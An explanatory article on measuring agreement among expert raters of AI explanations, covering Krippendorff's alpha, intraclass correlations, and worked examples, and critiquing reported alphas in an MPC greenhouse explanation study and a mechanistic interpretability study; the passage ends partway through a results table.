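# Low agreement among raters of AI explanations: Krippendorff's alpha, its causes and what it means for validation

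## What it means for raters of explanations to agree

Explainable AI (XAI) researchers build and evaluate explanations, which are texts, pictures or lists of factors that tell a person why a system gave an output or took an action. They often ask experts to score explanations from 1 to 5, and the experts often disagree. In *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026) asked seven specialists to score explanations of what an automatic controller had done. On the greenhouse explanations that the specialists had in common, their scores for technical accuracy had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.12. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, so the specialists agreed barely more than chance would produce. Naagarajan and colleagues still count the ratings as support for their method. They may be right, but that depends on what alpha measures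 and what the ratings are for.

### What raters score

The controllers in that study use model predictive control (MPC), which forecasts the system's future and picks the action that optimizes it within set limits. This can make their behaviour puzzling to an operator. In one example, the controller ran the heating at 70% at 07:45, although the greenhouse was at a comfortable 21.9 °C. According to the explanation, the forecast was for 5 °C outside and no sun, and without heating the greenhouse would have dropped to 17.5 °C by 10:30. An item is one such explanation, which several raters score. The raters saw the explanations on a web page alongside plots of the controller's forecasts and limits.

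Each rater gave four scores on a Likert scale, a short ordered scale that usually runs from 1 to 5. The scores covered clarity (logical structure), accuracy (technical correctness), trust (perceived reliability) and usefulness (value in operation). A rater can judge clarity from the text alone, but to judge accuracy the rater has to work out why the controller acted as it did. Trust and usefulness depend on the reader as much as on the text, since an engineer who runs a plant and a psychologist need different things from an explanation.

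All four scores record raters' impressions, so a panel can be wrong even about accuracy. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, stress that rating scales capture what people perceive, which can differ from how well a system performs. They sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that 9 used Likert ratings to assess whether a language model's output was factually correct and complete. The names of the dimensions also vary between fields. Research on generated text commonly uses fluency, coherence, relevance and factuality, though some teams may use "naturalness" for what others call "fluency".

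### Why studies report agreement

Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, explain why agreement matters by asking whether scores that people produce by judgment reflect properties of the items, on which others could also agree, or the quirks of the particular people who scored them. If a second panel would have given quite different scores, an average of 3.3 out of 5 describes the first panel more than it describes the explanations.

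Poor agreement can also be a sign of a fault in the study itself. Elangovan and colleagues list vague instructions, overly complex tasks, unsuitable raters, small samples and the rating scale among the usual causes. They recommend always measuring agreement, but cite a 2019 count in which only 18% of papers with human evaluation reported it.

According to Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, the measurement is meaningful only if raters work independently, follow the same written instructions and are similar enough that one could replace another. Raters who discuss their scores, or who have a stake in the outcome, produce agreement that looks better than it is. The seven specialists worked independently, but it is much less clear that they could replace one another, since the panel combined four control engineers, a mathematician and two psychologists.

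### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently repeated or independent measurements give the same result. Validity is whether they measure what the researcher wants to measure, and measurements can have either property without the other.

Agreement among raters does not show that their ratings are valid, because they can share a bias. For example, a fluent explanation might blame humidity for a heating decision that in fact came from a cold forecast, while a clumsily worded one names the right cause. If every rater gives the fluent explanation a 5 for accuracy and the clumsy one a 2, agreement is perfect, but the scores reflect fluency rather than correctness. People tend to take information that is easy to process as true, and Elangovan and colleagues warn that this tendency distorts ratings of factual content in particular. Artstein and Poesio make the same point in *Inter-Coder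 Agreement for Computational Linguistics* with the example of two witnesses who share a prejudice and are both wrong.

Raters can also agree poorly and still produce an accurate average, though such a case is harder to construct. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a prerequisite for validity, because when raters are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the scoring scheme does not suit the material. That holds for a single score, but averaging can remove random errors. If twenty engineers all judge only technical correctness, and each misses the right score by about a point in a random direction, any two of them will agree poorly, but most of their errors will cancel in the average. Ratings certainly contain some random error. Elangovan and colleagues cite an experiment on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed their rating when they scored the same item again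 shortly afterwards.

### How Krippendorff's alpha works

Alpha compares two amounts of disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

The observed disagreement, Dₒ, is the average squared distance between two ratings of the same explanation. The expected disagreement, Dₑ, is the average squared distance between any two ratings in the pool, regardless of rater or explanation. It is the disagreement we would expect if the ratings were unrelated to the explanations. When raters match on every explanation, Dₒ is 0 and alpha is 1. When two ratings of the same explanation are, on average, as far apart as two ratings picked at random, alpha is 0. Alpha is negative when raters disagree more than they would by chance.

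If rater A scores four explanations 2, 3, 4 and 5, and rater B scores the same four 1, 2, 3 and 4, their ratings of each explanation differ by one point. The observed disagreement Dₒ, which is the mean squared difference, is therefore 1.

For Dₑ, put all eight ratings together: 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5. They form 28 pairs. Three of the pairs are identical, twelve differ by one point, eight by two, four by three and one by four. The squared differences add up to 12 × 1 + 8 × 4 + 4 × 9 + 1 × 16 = 96, and 96/28 = 24/7, or about 3.43. So

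α = 1 − 1/(24/7) = 1 − 7/24 ≈ 0.71

The one-point gap is a leniency difference, a steady gap between raters across all items, and it alone keeps alpha below 1 here.

Alpha can also be read as 1 minus the share of the ratings' total variance that lies within items. Artstein and Poesio show that, with this kind of distance, Dₒ is twice the variance within items and Dₑ is twice the total variance. (In the example, the total variance is 12/7, so Dₑ is again 24/7.) Alpha therefore depends on how much the explanations differ from one another as well as on how closely the raters agree, so a set of explanations of similar quality can lower it.

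Two other measures give different results on the same eight ratings. Percent agreement, the share of items on which raters give identical scores, is 0% here, and it is not corrected for chance matches. Cronbach's alpha, a different statistic from Krippendorff's despite the name, is a perfect 1 because it measures whether the raters' scores rise and fall together, not whether they match.

#### Which distance to use

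The calculation above used the interval distance, the squared difference between two scores, which treats every step on the scale as equally large. The nominal distance, which suits categories with no order, is 0 if two scores match and 1 if they do not, so a 4 and a 5 count as the same amount of disagreement as a 1 and a 5.

The ordinal distance makes assumptions between those of these two, because it uses the order of the scores but not the size of the steps. The distance between two scores is the number of ratings in the pool that fall between them plus half of the ratings at each of the two scores, all squared. In one of Krippendorff's examples, raters gave nine 1s, thirteen 2s, ten 3s and five 4s. Before squaring, a 1 and a 2 are (9 + 13)/2 = 11 ranks apart, while a 3 and a 4 are (10 + 5)/2 = 7.5 ranks apart. The interval distance would count both gaps as 1.

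| Distance | Dₒ | Dₑ | Alpha for the two raters above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 1 | 0.89 | −0.12 |
| Ordinal | 3.13 | 11.57 | 0.73 |
| Interval | 1 | 3.43 | 0.71 |

A 1-to-5 scale is ordinal, since the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. For these two raters, the choice between ordinal and interval alpha hardly matters, but a nominal alpha would make their agreement look worse than chance. The choice also matters in real data. In a study by Hayes and Krippendorff, five observers rated on a four-step scale how newspaper articles portrayed an election challenger's chances. Their ordinal alpha was 0.76 and their nominal alpha only 0.48, because most of the disagreements were one step apart. An alpha is hard to interpret unless the study states which distance it used.

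#### Missing ratings

Experts skip items, or a study may give each of them only part of the set. Alpha can still be calculated because it uses pairs of ratings of the same item and does not need a complete table. Items with only one rating are excluded, since there is nothing to compare that rating with. The formula weights the pairs so that each remaining rating counts once, which keeps items with many raters from having too much influence. For example, an item with three ratings yields six ordered pairs, each with a weight of one half.

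Krippendorff works through an example with four observers and twelve items. Of the 48 possible ratings, 7 are missing and one can't be paired with another rating of the same item, which leaves 40. Alpha is 0.74 with the nominal distance, 0.82 with the ordinal and 0.85 with the interval.

### The customary thresholds

Researchers who report alpha commonly use two cut-offs that go back to Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and other media by human readers. A value of 0.80 or more counts as good, and values from 0.667 up to 0.80 allow tentative conclusions.

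*Reliability Measurement without Limits*, by Reidsma and Carletta, traces the 0.8 threshold for reliability to content analysis in the 1970s, when analysts coded two variables by hand and then looked for a correlation between them. Krippendorff had noticed that such correlations "tend to be insignificant" when reliability fell below 0.8. His argument also assumed that the disagreement was random noise, because patterned disagreement can create a false correlation.

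To test whether the rule carries over to machine learning, Reidsma and Carletta simulated coders who made different kinds of mistakes and trained a neural network on their labels. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, a related coefficient, and report that alpha gave much the same results. The network could learn despite random mistakes, even when agreement was very low. But when the coders overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its measured accuracy was higher than its true accuracy. In the worst case, this happened even with agreement above 0.8. They conclude that no single threshold can work for every use of the data.

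Krippendorff set no universal cut-off. Artstein and Poesio report that he offered the 0.67 boundary with great caution and later called even 0.800 "a pretty low standard". Hayes and Krippendorff say the minimum should depend on the research problem, and they estimate the risk that the true alpha falls short of it. In their newspaper example, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 0.81. The risk of falling short was about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and about 95% for a minimum of 0.80, so the same data would pass in one project and fail in another. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a software guide that draws on a later edition of Krippendorff's textbook, lists sample sizes for minimums of 0.667, 0.800 and 0.900.

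In practice, researchers use fixed cutoffs to label levels of agreement. *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, a study of pharmacists' interventions in German hospitals, classes values below 0.67 as poor. Landis and Koch proposed a more lenient scheme for kappa in 1977, which is popular in medicine and calls values between 0.2 and 0.4 "fair". Naagarajan and colleagues describe their alpha of 0.26 for clarity as moderate agreement, which is generous by either scheme. But XAI researchers mostly use ratings to compare the average scores of different explanation methods, and neither scheme was designed for that.

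### The intraclass correlation

Many studies report an intraclass correlation (ICC) instead of alpha. The ICC is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between items. Like alpha, it reaches 1 when raters match perfectly and the items differ. *Intraclass correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979) distinguishes six forms, and the choice among them depends on the statistical model and on how the researcher will use the ratings.

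For explanation studies the main distinction is between the reliability of one rater's score and the reliability of the average over all raters. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots’ Responses*, a study in which three evaluators scored 132 answers to dental patients' questions, gives the formulas for both:

ICC(2,1) = (MSB − MSE) / [MSB + (R − 1)MSE + R(MSR − MSE)/n]

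ICC(2,R) = (MSB − MSE) / [MSB + (MSR − MSE)/n]

Here n is the number of items and R the number of raters. The three mean squares come from an analysis of variance: MSB reflects differences between items, MSR differences between raters, and MSE the remaining variation. In the example with raters A and B, MSB is 10/3, MSR is 2 and MSE is 0, which gives a single-rater ICC of 0.77 and an averaged ICC of 0.87. Alpha was 0.71 on the same ratings because the two coefficients penalize the one-point gap slightly differently. Hayes and Krippendorff note that for two raters, alpha with interval distance equals the ICC Pearson introduced in 1901, although a correction in alpha makes the two differ slightly on very small samples.

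The averaged ICC is higher than the single-rater ICC whenever raters agree better than chance but imperfectly, and the gap can be large. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* used three raters, and its ICC for accuracy was 0.25 for a single rater and 0.50 for the average. For clarity, the values were 0.21 and 0.45. A study that reports only the averaged ICC can look far more reliable than one that reports the single-rater ICC, even if its raters agreed no better. Incomplete data make the choice of ICC harder still. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark point out in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* that earlier guidelines did not cover studies in which different items have partly different raters.

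Krippendorff's alpha measures the reliability of individual raters' scores. It does not rise just because a study adds raters, which Hayes and Krippendorff list among the requirements for a good measure of agreement. The alpha of 0.12 for accuracy therefore describes how well one specialist's score could stand in for another's. The average of all seven scores has its own reliability, which alpha does not measure.

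## Why alpha can be low even when raters rank explanations alike

Suppose rater A scores four explanations 4, 4, 5 and 4, and rater B scores them 3, 3, 4 and 3. Both rank the third explanation first and the other three equal. But because B scores every explanation one point lower, their interval alpha is 0, which is the level expected by chance.

The two ratings of each explanation differ by one point, so Dₒ is 1. The pool holds three 3s, four 4s and one 5. Of its 28 pairs, nine are identical, sixteen differ by one point and three by two points, so the squared differences add up to 16 × 1 + 3 × 4 = 28. Dₑ is therefore 28/28 = 1, and

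α = 1 − 1/1 = 0

The two raters whose scores ran from 1 to 5 had the same one-point gap and an alpha of 0.71. Alpha is lower here only because the explanations are so alike that the gap between the raters is as large as the typical distance between any two ratings in the pool.

### A formula for alpha

A simple model shows how this works in general. It treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + item quality + rater leniency + noise

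An item's quality is the same for every rater, a rater's leniency is the same for every item, and noise is the rest of the score. The variances of quality, leniency and noise are Vᵢ, Vᵣ and Vₑ, and we assume that each of k raters scores every item.

Two ratings of the same explanation share its quality, so they can differ only through leniency and noise. The average squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance, which gives

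Dₒ ≈ 2Vᵣ + 2Vₑ

Two ratings from anywhere in the pool almost always belong to different explanations if there are many of them, so quality now adds 2Vᵢ. Leniency adds 2Vᵣ only when the two ratings come from different raters, which happens about (k − 1)/k of the time:

Dₑ ≈ 2Vᵢ + 2Vᵣ(k − 1)/k + 2Vₑ

Putting both into α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ gives

α ≈ (Vᵢ − Vᵣ/k) / (Vᵢ + Vᵣ(k − 1)/k + Vₑ)

The formula above also follows from the intraclass correlation (ICC). *krippendorffsalpha* (Hughes, 2021) shows that interval alpha estimates the ICC of the one-way model, which splits ratings into item quality and noise and ignores who gave them. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) derives the same formula for the one-way ICC when raters differ in leniency.

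For raters A and B, Vᵢ is 0.25, Vᵣ is 0.5 and Vₑ is 0. With k = 2, the numerator is 0.25 − 0.5/2 = 0, as it should be. The table applies the formula to a panel of seven raters.

| Vᵢ (items) | Vᵣ (leniency) | Vₑ (noise) | Alpha for 7 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

The third row has no noise, so the seven raters put the explanations in exactly the same order with the same distances between them, yet their alpha is only 0.20. Replacing the explanations with a more varied set, as in the fourth row, raises alpha more than removing either the noise or the leniency differences.

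### Restricted range

Vᵢ depends on the set of explanations, regardless of who rates them. If a researcher tests only explanations from one well-tuned method, there may be little real difference between them, which lowers alpha no matter how careful the raters are.

In grant review, the estimated reliability of scores can fall to zero when only the best proposals are compared. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) analysed reviewers' scores for 72 proposals at the American Institute of Biological Sciences and 2,076 at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), most of them with three reviewers each. Across all proposals, the reliability of a single reviewer's score was 0.37 at the institute and 0.34 at the NIH. The researchers then ranked the proposals by average score and repeated the calculation on only the best ones. When they kept less than about 70% of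 the proposals, the estimate was zero in both datasets.

Part of that drop comes from how they chose the subsets. A high average of three scores is partly luck, so cutting the list by average score removes some of the chance variation between proposals along with the real variation. If a separate measure of quality had picked out the top 70% of a bell-shaped pool, the NIH figure would have fallen from 0.34 to about 0.20, and keeping only the top 18% would have lowered it to about 0.10. Erosheva and colleagues' survey of earlier work includes a similar observed value, a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.08 for 25 NIH proposals that had all won funding and so came from roughly the top 18%.

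In a second analysis of 25 funded proposals, estimated reliability was exactly zero, with a 95% confidence interval up to 0.14. Other researchers cited this result as evidence of "complete arbitrariness" in peer review. Erosheva and colleagues reject that reading, and the full-range figures support them. They add that the usual estimation methods can't return a negative variance and return zero instead, so with only two or three reviewers per proposal, the estimate can be exactly zero even when the true value is higher.

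Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, advise researchers to label any reliability figure from a narrow set "local". That label would suit many studies of explanations. An alpha near zero on twenty good explanations doesn't show whether the raters would have spotted a bad one. Hayes and Krippendorff require the items to be a random sample, or nearly one, of the material whose reliability is in question, and a hand-picked set of good explanations is not a random sample of what a system will produce. But if the purpose of the study is to choose among good explanations, the narrow set is the right one to test, and a low alpha means that researchers can't rely on a single rater's scores to choose.

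### Leniency differences

Leniency enters the formula twice. It lowers the numerator and raises the denominator, so it can pull alpha well below the level at which raters agree about the relative merits of the explanations. For the panel in the first row of the table, three coefficients give three answers:

- The consistency ICC, Vᵢ/(Vᵢ + Vₑ), leaves leniency out and comes to 0.29.
- The agreement ICC, Vᵢ/(Vᵢ + Vᵣ + Vₑ), counts leniency as error and comes to 0.17. This is the single-rater ICC(2,1).
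- Alpha, like the one-way ICC, comes to 0.11.

Liljequist and colleagues call the one-way ICC "invalid and misleading" when raters differ in leniency, because it then estimates neither the agreement ICC nor the consistency ICC. They recommend calculating all three. Leniency differences are negligible if the three values are nearly equal, but not if consistency is clearly higher than agreement. An F-test can confirm whether raters differ in leniency. The expected F value is roughly 1 + nVᵣ/Vₑ for n items, so with twenty explanations and the variances above it would be about 21, compared with about 1 for equally lenient raters.

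Hayes and Krippendorff, by contrast, want a measure that treats raters as interchangeable. They object to Cohen's kappa partly because systematic disagreement between two raters can inflate it. Their view makes sense when different raters score different explanations, because an explanation scored by a strict rater will look worse than it is. It is less convincing when one panel scores everything and the researcher only wants to know which explanations are better. As a compromise, *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* proposes separate measures of systematic and random disagreement to report beside alpha.

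Alpha is advertised as independent of the number of raters, but this holds only if the raters are equally lenient, because the formula contains k wherever it contains Vᵣ. With the variances in the first row, alpha would be −0.05 for two raters, 0.11 for seven and 0.17 for a very large panel.

### What a negative alpha means

Krippendorff attributes negative alpha values to sampling error or systematic disagreement. If raters are equally lenient and their noise is independent, sampling error is the only explanation. Liljequist and colleagues describe a negative one-way ICC as "simply a bad (unfortunate) estimate", which is more likely when there are few items. But if raters differ in leniency, the formula gives a negative alpha whenever Vᵢ is smaller than Vᵣ/k, however many items are collected.

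Alpha can't fall indefinitely. If the explanations are all equally good and there is no noise, only leniency is left, and the formula reduces to −1/(k − 1). This is the floor for a large set of items. It is −1 for two raters, −0.5 for three and about −0.17 for seven, so a slightly negative alpha from a large panel may be near the lowest value possible. (Negative values do occur in practice, for instance with three psychiatrists who shared a scoring rubric.)

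Very different sets of ratings can produce the same negative alpha. Suppose A gives all four explanations a 4 and B gives all four a 3. Dₒ is 1, Dₑ is 16/28, and alpha is −0.75, the lowest possible value for two raters and four items. If A instead scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5 while B scores them 5, 4, 3 and 2, Dₒ is 5, Dₑ is 20/7, and alpha is again −0.75. The raters see no difference between the explanations in the first case and rank them in opposite orders in the second, but telling the two cases apart requires looking at the scores themselves.

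### Disagreement that only looks like noise

All the remaining variation counts as noise in the model, but some of it may be systematic. An engineer might give a detailed explanation of a heating decision a 5 for usefulness and a two-line version a 2, while a psychologist does the reverse. Statisticians call this a rater-by-item interaction. Neither rater is more lenient overall, so the difference does not count towards Vᵣ. Liljequist and colleagues start with a separate term for the interaction, then merge it with random error because the two have the same effect on the ICC. Both explanations in the example average 3.5, even though each suits only one of the readers.

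To separate interaction from random error, a study needs some repeat ratings. Raters are applying different standards if they reproduce their own scores but not each other's, whereas the problem is random error if they can't reproduce their own scores either. *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (Hughes, 2022) includes repeat ratings from two radiologists. Each of them twice graded 47 scans of fetuses with a hole in the diaphragm for how far the liver had moved into the chest. Alpha was 0.98 or 0.99 between each radiologist's first and second grades and 0.97 between the two radiologists, so their standards could have differed very little.

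Like most raters of explanations, the radiologists had five grades, but each grade described something visible. Grade 2, for example, meant that the liver filled less than half of the chest on the affected side. A 4 for "trust" has no such definite meaning. (The scans also ranged from no displacement to severe displacement, so the high alpha is partly due to a large Vᵢ.) Even simple instructions can be ambiguous. Elangovan and colleagues repeat an example in which people asked whether a picture contains a dog soon need to know whether a wolf or a partly visible dog counts.

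Vague labels can add to either variance. If one rater always reserves 5 for perfection and another uses it for anything acceptable, the two differ in leniency. If a rater's idea of a 4 drifts during the session, or depends on which explanation came before, the result is noise. Noise is probably worst for mediocre explanations, since people repeat their very high and very low ratings more consistently than those in between, according to research on recommendation systems that Elangovan and colleagues cite.

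### Skewed scores

Experts often give nearly everything a 4 or a 5. Suppose two raters each score the same twenty explanations, giving 19 fives and one 4, but they give the 4 to different explanations. They match on 18 of the 20 and never differ by more than one point. The observed disagreement, Dₒ, is 2/20 = 0.1. Their 40 ratings include 38 fives and 2 fours, so 76 of the 780 possible pairs differ. The disagreement expected by chance, Dₑ, is therefore 0.097, and alpha is −0.03.

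If we add one explanation so bad that both raters give it a 1, alpha jumps to 0.94, even though their ratings of the other twenty haven't changed. The new item differs so much from the rest that it raises the expected disagreement, Dₑ, from 0.097 to 1.54. A researcher could therefore get a high alpha by deliberately including an obvious failure, but this would show only that the raters can recognize one.

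Both values are correct, each for a different question. In the original set, the raters agree that the explanations are excellent but disagree about which ones fall slightly short, and alpha measures only the disagreement. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), a study of language models as safety raters, reports raw percent agreement alongside alpha to help distinguish inconsistent judging from the effect of lopsided scores.

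In *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder* (2025), experts scored a human analysis of the disorder and analyses by three language models. Alpha was 0.81 for Claude's analysis and 0.84 for Gemini's but only 0.55 for the human one, which had the highest average score, 4.56. The study attributes the low alpha to skew, since the scores varied mostly between 4 and 5 and about 86% were within one point of each other. Skew is a plausible cause, but larger disagreements also contributed. The scores for the human analysis ranged from 3 to 5, so the other 14% were two points apart, and the squared distance used in alpha counts each of those four times as heavily as a one-point difference.

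### The choice of distance again

The formula assumes the interval distance. For raters A and B at the start of this section, alpha is 0 with the interval distance, −0.075 with the ordinal and −0.47 with the nominal. The ordinal value is slightly lower than the interval value because most ratings are 3 or 4, and the ordinal distance treats a step from 3 to 4 as larger than a step from 4 to a rarely used 5. When scores are skewed, the ordinal distance can therefore give more weight to the small disagreements that matter least.

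"Ordinal alpha" can also refer to different calculations in different studies. Hughes's package for the statistical language R treats the steps of an ordinal scale as equally large, so its ordinal alpha is the same as its interval alpha. For the scores of A and B, it would give 0, while Krippendorff's definition gives −0.075. The difference is usually small. It is much more harmful to replace squared differences with absolute ones in the hope of making alpha less sensitive to outliers. Hughes warns against this because it biases alpha substantially downwards.

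Fleiss' kappa, a common alternative for panels, has the same defect as alpha with a nominal distance, because it counts every disagreement equally, whatever its size. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, kappa exaggerates disagreement between raters whose scores are close and can understate it between raters at opposite ends of the scale.

### Sampling error

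The formula is for many items, but studies of explanations often have few, and alpha then tends to come out too low. Dₑ is calculated from all pairs of ratings, including pairs for the same explanation, which usually lie close together and make Dₑ too small. These pairs hardly matter in a large study, but with two raters and four explanations they are 4 of the 28 pairs. The formula gives 0.74 for the widely spread explanations, whereas the actual calculation gave 0.71.

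Hughes measured this bias by simulating 64 ratings, divided differently between items and raters. The largest bias was nearly 10% with 16 items and 4 raters, about 15% with 8 of each, and about 30% with 4 items and 16 raters. The bias can therefore be greatest when many experts rate a few explanations. He recommends the standard formula for the one-way ICC, which gives 0.74 in the example, unless there are few items and many raters.

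Uncertainty in the estimate of alpha is a bigger problem than bias. Researchers usually measure it with a bootstrap, which draws items at random from the data, with repeats, and recalculates alpha thousands of times. In 2021 Hughes recommended a version that recalculates the observed disagreement (Dₒ) each time but keeps the expected disagreement (Dₑ) fixed, and he reported that it did well in simulations. A year later he found that its intervals were far too narrow in small samples. They were adequate when the true alpha was low but quickly got worse as it rose. His replacement method leaves out one item at a time and measures how much the result changes.

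He tried both the bootstrap and the new method on Krippendorff's example with four observers and twelve items. The bootstrap gave a range for alpha of 0.46 to 1.00, and the new method gave 0.23 to 0.95. Removing one item, to which the four observers had given four different codes, raised the customary estimate of alpha from 0.74 to 0.86.

Low alpha values are also uncertain. Suppose that seven equally lenient raters score ten explanations and the one-way ICC is 0.10. The standard 95% interval, which assumes normally distributed scores, runs from about −0.04 to 0.42, so it includes both chance-level agreement and a value four times the estimate. In such a study, alphas of 0.10 for accuracy and 0.25 for clarity would not show that raters agreed less about accuracy.

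### Which causes threaten a conclusion

Most studies of explanations test whether one method scores higher than another. If every rater scores both methods, leniency cancels out, because a strict rater takes the same amount off each. The alpha of 0.20 in the noise-free row of the table would then not be a problem. But if three of the seven raters scored one method and four scored the other, a leniency variance of 0.5 would typically make the two averages differ by about half a point, even if the methods were equally good. Leniency also stops cancelling near the top of the scale, where a generous rater who has already given one method a 5 cannot give a better method a higher score.

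Restricted range undermines a ranking of individual explanations, but not a claim about their general quality, such as that raters found nearly all of them clear. Random noise makes every average less precise without favouring either method, and adding raters can reduce its effect. Vague labels matter most for claims about absolute scores. An average trust score of 4.2 means little if raters interpreted a 4 differently, although a comparison by the same raters may still hold.

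Differences in what raters value are the most serious cause, because they can change which method comes out ahead. Suppose engineers prefer method A by one point and psychologists prefer method B by one point. A panel of four engineers and two psychologists will favour A by a third of a point on average, while a panel of two engineers and four psychologists will favour B by the same amount. Recruiting a hundred more people in the same proportions would make each panel's average more precise, but the two panels would still disagree.

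## Expert panels that rated AI explanations

In published studies, Krippendorff's alpha for expert panels that rated AI explanations ranges from slightly below 0 to 0.9. Researchers usually attribute low values to differences in the raters' backgrounds or to the difficulty of the task. The figures they report provide a partial test of both ideas.

### The greenhouse panel

In May 2026, Naagarajan and colleagues set out to explain a greenhouse controller that adjusts ventilation, CO₂ injection, heating and cooling every 15 minutes. Suppose the temperature is 22 °C and must stay below 25 °C, but strong sun would raise it to 28 °C three steps later. A thermostat would wait until 25 °C to start cooling. A model predictive control (MPC) system plans actions for the whole forecast period, carries out only the first, which here is to start cooling, and then replans with fresh measurements. The current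 readings do not reveal why it starts cooling, because it is responding to a predicted temperature that the greenhouse never reaches.

Their method, Hierarchical Causal Abduction (HCA), looks for such causes by testing five kinds of reason in a fixed order: an active safety limit, a lack of workable alternatives, a predicted violation, a lower cost and a pattern in past data. For the greenhouse, it removes a limit from the problem, solves it again and checks whether the predicted climate breaks that limit. HCA adopts the first reason the evidence supports, and the language model GPT-4o turns the evidence into prose.

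The panel consisted of four control engineers with 3 to 8 years of experience, one mathematician, and two psychologists with 6 to 13 years. Each had 26 scenarios to rate, drawn from a greenhouse, a building's heating and ventilation system, and a chemical process. Seven experts rating every scenario would produce 182 ratings, but the reported total is 155, so some experts probably did not rate them all.

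| Score | Average (1 to 5) | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 3.43 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy | 3.29 | 0.12 |
| Trust | 3.21 | 0.14 |
| Usefulness | 3.08 | not reported |

In their key findings, Naagarajan and colleagues describe the clarity result as "strong consensus" and the results for accuracy and trust as "moderate agreement". But an average measures how high the scores are, not how close together they are. Seven specialists would average 3.43 whether they gave an explanation 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4 or 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 5 and 5. Later in the paper, Naagarajan and colleagues do call the agreement low. The averages are also not very high, and the one for usefulness is barely above the midpoint of the scale.

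Naagarajan and colleagues don't give confidence intervals for the alphas or say how many shared greenhouse scenarios they used to calculate them. If a third of the 26 scenarios came from the greenhouse and all seven specialists scored them, the alphas would rest on about nine scenarios. With so few, alphas of 0.12 for accuracy and 0.26 for clarity do not show that the specialists agreed less about accuracy than about clarity.

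### Mixed backgrounds or a hard task?

Naagarajan and colleagues consider the low agreement normal for this kind of evaluation and cite earlier XAI studies with similar values. They attribute it to the complexity of the task and the variety of the raters, arguing that control theorists value mathematical rigour while practitioners want simple insights they can act on.

Different priorities would explain disagreement about usefulness better than disagreement about accuracy, because whether a cold forecast caused the heating does not depend on what a rater wants. But accuracy has the lowest alpha, and there is no alpha for usefulness. Naagarajan and colleagues also do not break the scores down by profession or identify which engineers were theorists and which were practitioners, so readers can't tell whether raters with similar backgrounds agreed more.

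The published alpha limits how much of the disagreement can be explained by differences between professions. Seven raters form 21 pairs: six of engineers, one of psychologists and 14 that cross professions. An alpha of 0.12 for accuracy means that disagreement, averaged over all the pairs, was 88% of what chance would produce. If specialists from different professions agreed no better than chance, their 14 pairs would average 100% and the other seven would have to average 64%, since (14 × 100 + 7 × 64)/21 = 88. Even then, alpha among people of the same profession would be only about 0.36. For it to reach 0.8, specialists from different professions would have to disagree about 22% more than chance would produce, which would require something like opposite standards.

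Complexity more convincingly explains the low agreement on accuracy, as one of the paper's own examples shows. The explanation for the heating at 07:45 describes 18 °C as a hard safety limit. In the controller's specification, the hard limit is 14 °C, and 18 °C is the bottom of a comfort range that the controller may leave with a penalty. A rater who checks the specification might take off two points for accuracy, while one who checks only whether the cold forecast caused the heating might take off none.

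HCA's failures can also lead raters to disagree. Naagarajan and colleagues found incomplete explanations in 14 of 176 scenarios. They describe the failures as errors of emphasis, in which HCA ranks the wrong evidence first, rather than false statements about physics. Raters could reasonably differ on whether a true but badly weighted explanation deserves a 2 or a 4 for technical correctness.

Even so, the complexity explanation is untested. If complexity caused the disagreement, alpha should be lower for the chemical process, which has 11 controls and 64 variables in total, than for the greenhouse, which has four controls. Naagarajan and colleagues calculated alpha only for the greenhouse. Average clarity was similar, at 3.52 for the greenhouse and 3.39 for the chemical process.

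They do not discuss restricted range, which is at least as plausible a cause. The explanations may have been too alike, since the raters' web page showed explanations from HCA, apparently from no other method, and the alphas come from a single greenhouse. In the variance model, an item variance of 0.2 could give seven raters an alpha of 0.11, almost exactly the value for accuracy, even with no difference between professions.

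Naagarajan and colleagues write that methods with better automated scores also received higher accuracy ratings from the experts, which implies that the experts rated methods other than HCA, but the paper doesn't include those ratings. If the alphas did cover other methods, the explanations were probably more varied, and restricted range would be a weaker explanation for the low agreement. The experts also compared HCA with two other methods in pairs and mostly preferred it, but this preference does not make the 1-to-5 scores more reliable.

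### The Manifestation Unit study

Agreement was even closer to chance in a study from July 2026. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) turn statistics about the parts of a neural network, such as which kinds of picture a part responds to, into structured records called Manifestation Units. Users can ask what a part does, and a language model answers from these records.

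Nine raters scored answers about a network that generates faces, and nine scored answers about one that classifies small pictures. Three of the 15 raters scored both. They used seven 5-point scales, including ones for correctness, usefulness and trustworthiness. The agreement figures below are averages over the seven scales.

| | Face generator | Picture classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, beginners | 4.17 | 4.40 |
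| Average score, intermediate raters | 4.11 | 4.00 |
| Average score, experts | 3.76 | 3.75 |
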